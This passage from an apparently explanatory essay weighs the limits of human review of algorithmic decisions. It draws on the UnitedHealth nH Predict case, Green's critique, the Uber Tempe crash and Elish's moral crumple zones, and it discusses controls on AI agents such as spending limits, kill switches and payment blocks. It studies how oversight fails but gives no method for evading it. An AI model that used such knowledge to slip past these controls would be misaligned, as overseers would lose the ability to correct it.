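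UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says that the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that medical directors make those decisions based on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Similarly, an employer that promises in its contracts or notices that "a person makes every decision" may have to prove it, even where no AI law requires a reviewer.

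### Whether anyone has earned credit for effective oversight

No published decision from 2026 appears to have cleared an organisation, or reduced its fine, for proving that its reviewers caught errors. The Amsterdam District Court came close in 2021 when it accepted Uber's two-person procedure, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The jury blamed the driver, who was supervising the car, so its verdict is not evidence that his supervision made the car safer.

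Good evidence could still succeed despite the lack of such decisions. A regulator satisfied with a company's answers may close the case without publishing anything, and a claimant whose lawyer sees strong test results may settle or give up. But companies have no precedent for what detection rate a court would accept, or how much a regulator would reduce a fine for achieving it.

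## Objections to relying on human review, and proposed alternatives

Companies don't know what detection rate a court would accept. Some critics think lawmakers should not have relied on human reviewers before anyone had measured what reviewers can do. Others worry that reviewers may take the blame for systems they hardly control.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on how people should oversee algorithms in government. He sorted them into three groups:

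- Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Ten of these concern American risk assessment tools, such as scores that estimate a defendant's risk of another arrest.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful", so that a token reviewer is not enough.

Green first claims that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. Restrictions on solely automated decisions cover few of the controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision in courts and child welfare. They also give agencies a reason to add a nominal reviewer.

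Discretion helps only if people use it at the right moments. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges using risk assessment tools often overrode them, but typically to detain defendants whom the tools had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

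Under policies that require meaningful input, reviewers are generally expected to have the authority to override the system, to understand it, and to weigh its output against everything else they know. Green replies that judges already have this authority, and it has not improved their decisions. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. A score can also change what people pay attention to without their noticing. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

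Green's second claim is that oversight requirements make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change some sentences, the court needed to know whether it was good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion does not show that.

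Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief also blamed them, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen the software.

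As part of this second claim, Green argues that even if reviewers caught every error, their review would not make an unjust use of an algorithm just, and would make that use harder for critics to oppose. This argument is persuasive if the objection to police facial recognition is the surveillance itself. It is much less persuasive against hiring software whose main fault is poor transcription, because catching the transcription errors would remove most of the harm.

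### Proof before use

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
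| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination. Researchers would begin with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use the system. The agency could go ahead only if these tests suggested that people could oversee the algorithm and that it improved their decisions. It would also need a plan for monitoring both afterwards.

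The agency would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

Such a rule might have stopped Michigan's unemployment agency. If about 85 percent of the fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, a trial of 100 cases would have exposed the problem before the system accused tens of thousands of people. Smaller faults would be harder to find this way, and participants may pay more attention in a laboratory than at work. Green's plan also puts the burden of proof on the new system, so an agency whose officials make worse decisions without it can carry on without testing anything.

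### How much of human oversight the argument covers

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. His evidence therefore has little bearing on a technician who compares error rates between groups, an auditor who runs seeded error tests, or a compliance officer who can suspend the software. His alternative still relies on human judgement, but moves it to an earlier stage and gives it to officials and elected representatives, who have more power.

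Even for single outputs, the evidence suggests that human review is unreliable rather than useless. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers resisted from about a fifth to three quarters of wrong outputs. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an exception, because child welfare staff there overrode many of a screening tool's errors. His conclusion that agencies should assume oversight is ineffective until they show otherwise is easier to defend than the claim that people cannot oversee AI effectively.

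### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which she had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

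The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of human oversight as a fail-safe. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, an Uber test car hit her at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo. In the driver's seat was an operator whose task was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

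The safety driver was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. Bus & Motorcoach News, citing the investigators' findings, reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At about 40 miles per hour, a car travels roughly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds.

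According to *Blind Spot*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, the system kept reclassifying Herzberg before the crash and restarted its tracking each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. Instead, the car began to slow gradually, and alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was less than four metres away.

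Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving, because the two were incompatible, according to Streetsblog USA. This left only the operator to brake in an emergency. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while some competitors kept two. A second person might have watched the road, and would at least have discouraged the operator from watching a video.

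The investigators found that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff. They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber as a company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so it bore some of the financial cost.

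Tempe fits Elish's concept only in part. The operator had a working brake and several seconds in which an attentive driver might have used it, and nobody made her look at her phone. Her own conduct was a real cause of the death. But Uber had decided to rely on one person's unbroken attention during long, mostly uneventful drives, although psychologists had known for decades that such attention fades. The prosecution punished the lapse and left the design of the job alone. (In the Tesla case, by contrast, the jury could divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer.)

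According to Fortune, Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber's claim is right, an engineering change could have removed the need for the operator to notice her.

### Other things a reviewer can be for

Green mostly judges reviewers by whether they improve decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that regulators should decide what they want a person to do before requiring one. Besides correcting errors, a person may protect the dignity of those affected, give reasons for a decision, answer for it afterwards, or slow the process down.

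Slowing things down, which they call friction, can help even if the reviewer notices nothing. Suppose the hiring software has 400 rejections ready to send, all affected by the same transcription fault. A manager releases 40 a day without reading them. If an applicant complains on the third morning and the employer stops the process, 80 rejections have gone out, not 400. The manager's detection rate was zero, but her slowness gave somebody else time to find the fault. (A timer would have done the same at lower cost.)

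The other roles are harder to automate. A defendant may value hearing a judge explain a sentence, and being able to answer, even if the judge's predictions are no better than the score's. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to have considered her circumstances. But human review meets these needs only if the reviewer gives the case real attention. An employer misleads an applicant if it tells her "a member of our team reviewed your application" when that person spent five seconds on it. An employer that holds the reviewer accountable without giving them the necessary knowledge and power puts them in the position Elish describes.

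A reviewer who catches few errors can therefore still be worth having for the sake of dignity or accountability, but her employer can't count those benefits as risk reduction. If she catches 10 percent of the wrong scores, the other 90 percent still do harm.

Crootof and colleagues also warn about the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. Regulators fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. But a hybrid system has problems of its own. Even if the software is consistent and the manager is good at reading people, she may see a score of 38 and then watch the video looking for reasons to agree with the score. Requiring her to be present does nothing to prevent this, though a rule on when she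 sees the score might.

### Distrust built into institutions

Laux, who also examined the AI Act's duty on automation bias, takes his remedy from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a democracy partly because its institutions assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and guard against this with elections, courts and separated powers. He proposes that AI oversight make the same assumption about human overseers and include similar safeguards, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust".

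Under Laux's proposals, organisations would have to justify their oversight with evidence of competence, publish how it works, and face appeals or legal claims when it fails. Groups would carry out important checks, no single oversight body would have too much power, and auditors would rotate, since an auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a client. Laux also thinks the two-person check on biometric matches should include a third person if its purpose is better judgement, because two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their views.

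A third reviewer could reduce errors in the earlier hiring example. One manager who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of correct outputs leaves 295 errors in 10,000 applications. Three such managers who decide by majority leave about 179 if they err independently. If all three miss the same errors, they leave about 203, and almost all of the improvement comes from wrongly changing fewer correct outputs.

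The main weakness of the proposal, which Laux largely concedes, is that his principles do more to address bad incentives than lack of skill. Groups can amplify their members' errors, and rotation removes auditors just as they are learning how a system fails. Three people who all read the same garbled transcript will still judge it poorly, even if the institution guards well against bad motives.

### Responsibility at the top

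Financial regulators have begun to focus on accountability at higher levels of the organisation. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. In June, Breeden (2026), one of the Bank's deputy governors, said in *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

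For now, this mostly concerns future systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 percent reported agents with broad autonomy.

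The FCA wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, a senior manager can delay a launch, pay for a second operator or refuse to buy the product. Holding senior managers responsible for the outcome places responsibility with people who have more control over it, and gives them a reason to find out whether their reviewers catch anything.

But the senior manager may not know enough to use that power well. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* notes that firms typically spread accountability, knowledge and access to data across separate technology, compliance and risk departments. Much of the knowledge may lie outside the firm. In the October survey, 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party systems. If regulators punish the manager for faults she could not have discovered, they only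 shift misplaced blame from the reviewer to her. If they excuse her because she commissioned the usual reports, the firm can again use paperwork as proof of care. Penalties imposed afterwards also don't correct the wrong output a customer has already received.

### Automatic limits with people behind them

A firm could let software enforce fixed limits and ask a person to review an action only when it would exceed them. A shopping agent might be free to spend up to £200 a day, with any purchase that would exceed that total waiting for its owner's approval. Fatigue doesn't affect the limit, and the owner reviews a few unusual requests instead of hundreds of routine ones.

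Breeden suggests considering safeguards similar to circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, describes payment systems as a point at which agents can be controlled. An agent can do little shopping if its payments are blocked, and the block is easy to lift.

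Firms have made similar suggestions. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. These firms know the practical difficulties, but they also stand to save money if regulators expect fewer manual checks.

The strongest objection is that a limit can do serious damage even when it works as intended. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an industry group asked what would happen if a kill switch shut down a faulty system but also impeded payments across the financial system. A limit also cannot catch problems its designer did not measure. The shopping agent could make 40 wrong purchases of £5 every day without exceeding its £200 limit. In hiring, a rule can block scores based on bad audio, but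 no numerical threshold can distinguish a fair score of 38 from an unfair one.

### Appeals, and not using the system

Stronger appeal rights would involve the person who often knows most about the error. For example, an applicant who receives her transcript with the rejection can see at once if the software misheard her.

Green objects that appeals place the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the time, money or knowledge to appeal. If software wrongly rejects 500 applicants, one in ten appeals, and nine in ten appeals succeed, then appeals correct 45 of the errors. A reviewer who detects 60 percent of the errors would correct 300, and appeals would match that only if two thirds of the wrongly rejected applicants appealed. An employer could increase the number of appeals by explaining the decision clearly and keeping the vacancy open until appeals are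 decided. Applicants who never learn that software was involved will still not appeal, and the people who judge the appeals can also suffer from automation bias.

The remaining option is not to use the system. Green recommends this when a use violates fundamental rights, or when an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it expects people to override it regularly. The agency should improve the algorithm if it can and otherwise stop using it, rather than rely on reviewers to make up for its flaws.

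The harm from rejecting an algorithm depends on what replaces it. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and consistently than public servants. If officials working alone would wrongly refuse 10 percent of claimants, and software with a reviewer would wrongly refuse 6 percent, then rejecting the software leads to four more wrongful refusals per hundred claimants. Officials working alone also seldom leave records that would let anyone discover this. Green replies, correctly, that an agency can reform without buying an algorithm, but it would have to choose another reform and make it work.

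### What defenders of review reply

One reply is that many failed checks were badly designed, and organisations can redesign them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such checks as the product of many technical decisions and finds that their failures are often outside the human's control. It argues that the law should distinguish between more and less effective arrangements when assigning responsibility, and avoid scapegoating reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise trace automation bias partly to design and context, which providers and deployers can change.

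The Swedish breast screening trial shows that a well-planned division of work between people and AI can succeed. Green accepts that better design could help, and he sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that better design can solve the whole problem, citing Bainbridge's irony that people have to check a system that outperforms them. His doubt is strongest where the reviewer has no independent evidence, and weaker in the hiring case, where a manager can compare the transcript with the video.

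Defenders also point out that without a reviewer, nobody may be able to explain or correct a decision. An informed person with no technical expertise could have stopped Glovo's message to the dead rider. An employer that dismisses all its recruiters may later have no one who can work out why an applicant scored 38, or run the process by hand when the software fails.

That is a good reason to keep capable people with access to the files and the power to change results. It doesn't follow that one of them has to approve every output, since an employer could assign the same people to appeals, random checks and unusual cases. Green doesn't want to remove people and let the algorithm run by itself either. He and the defenders differ mainly on what an organisation must show before using the system. Defenders would let it start with a reasonable design and improve the check as evidence comes in,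 while Green would keep the system switched off until tests show that the check works. The choice matters most to the people assessed in the meantime, because under the defenders' approach they are harmed by any errors the organisation learns from.
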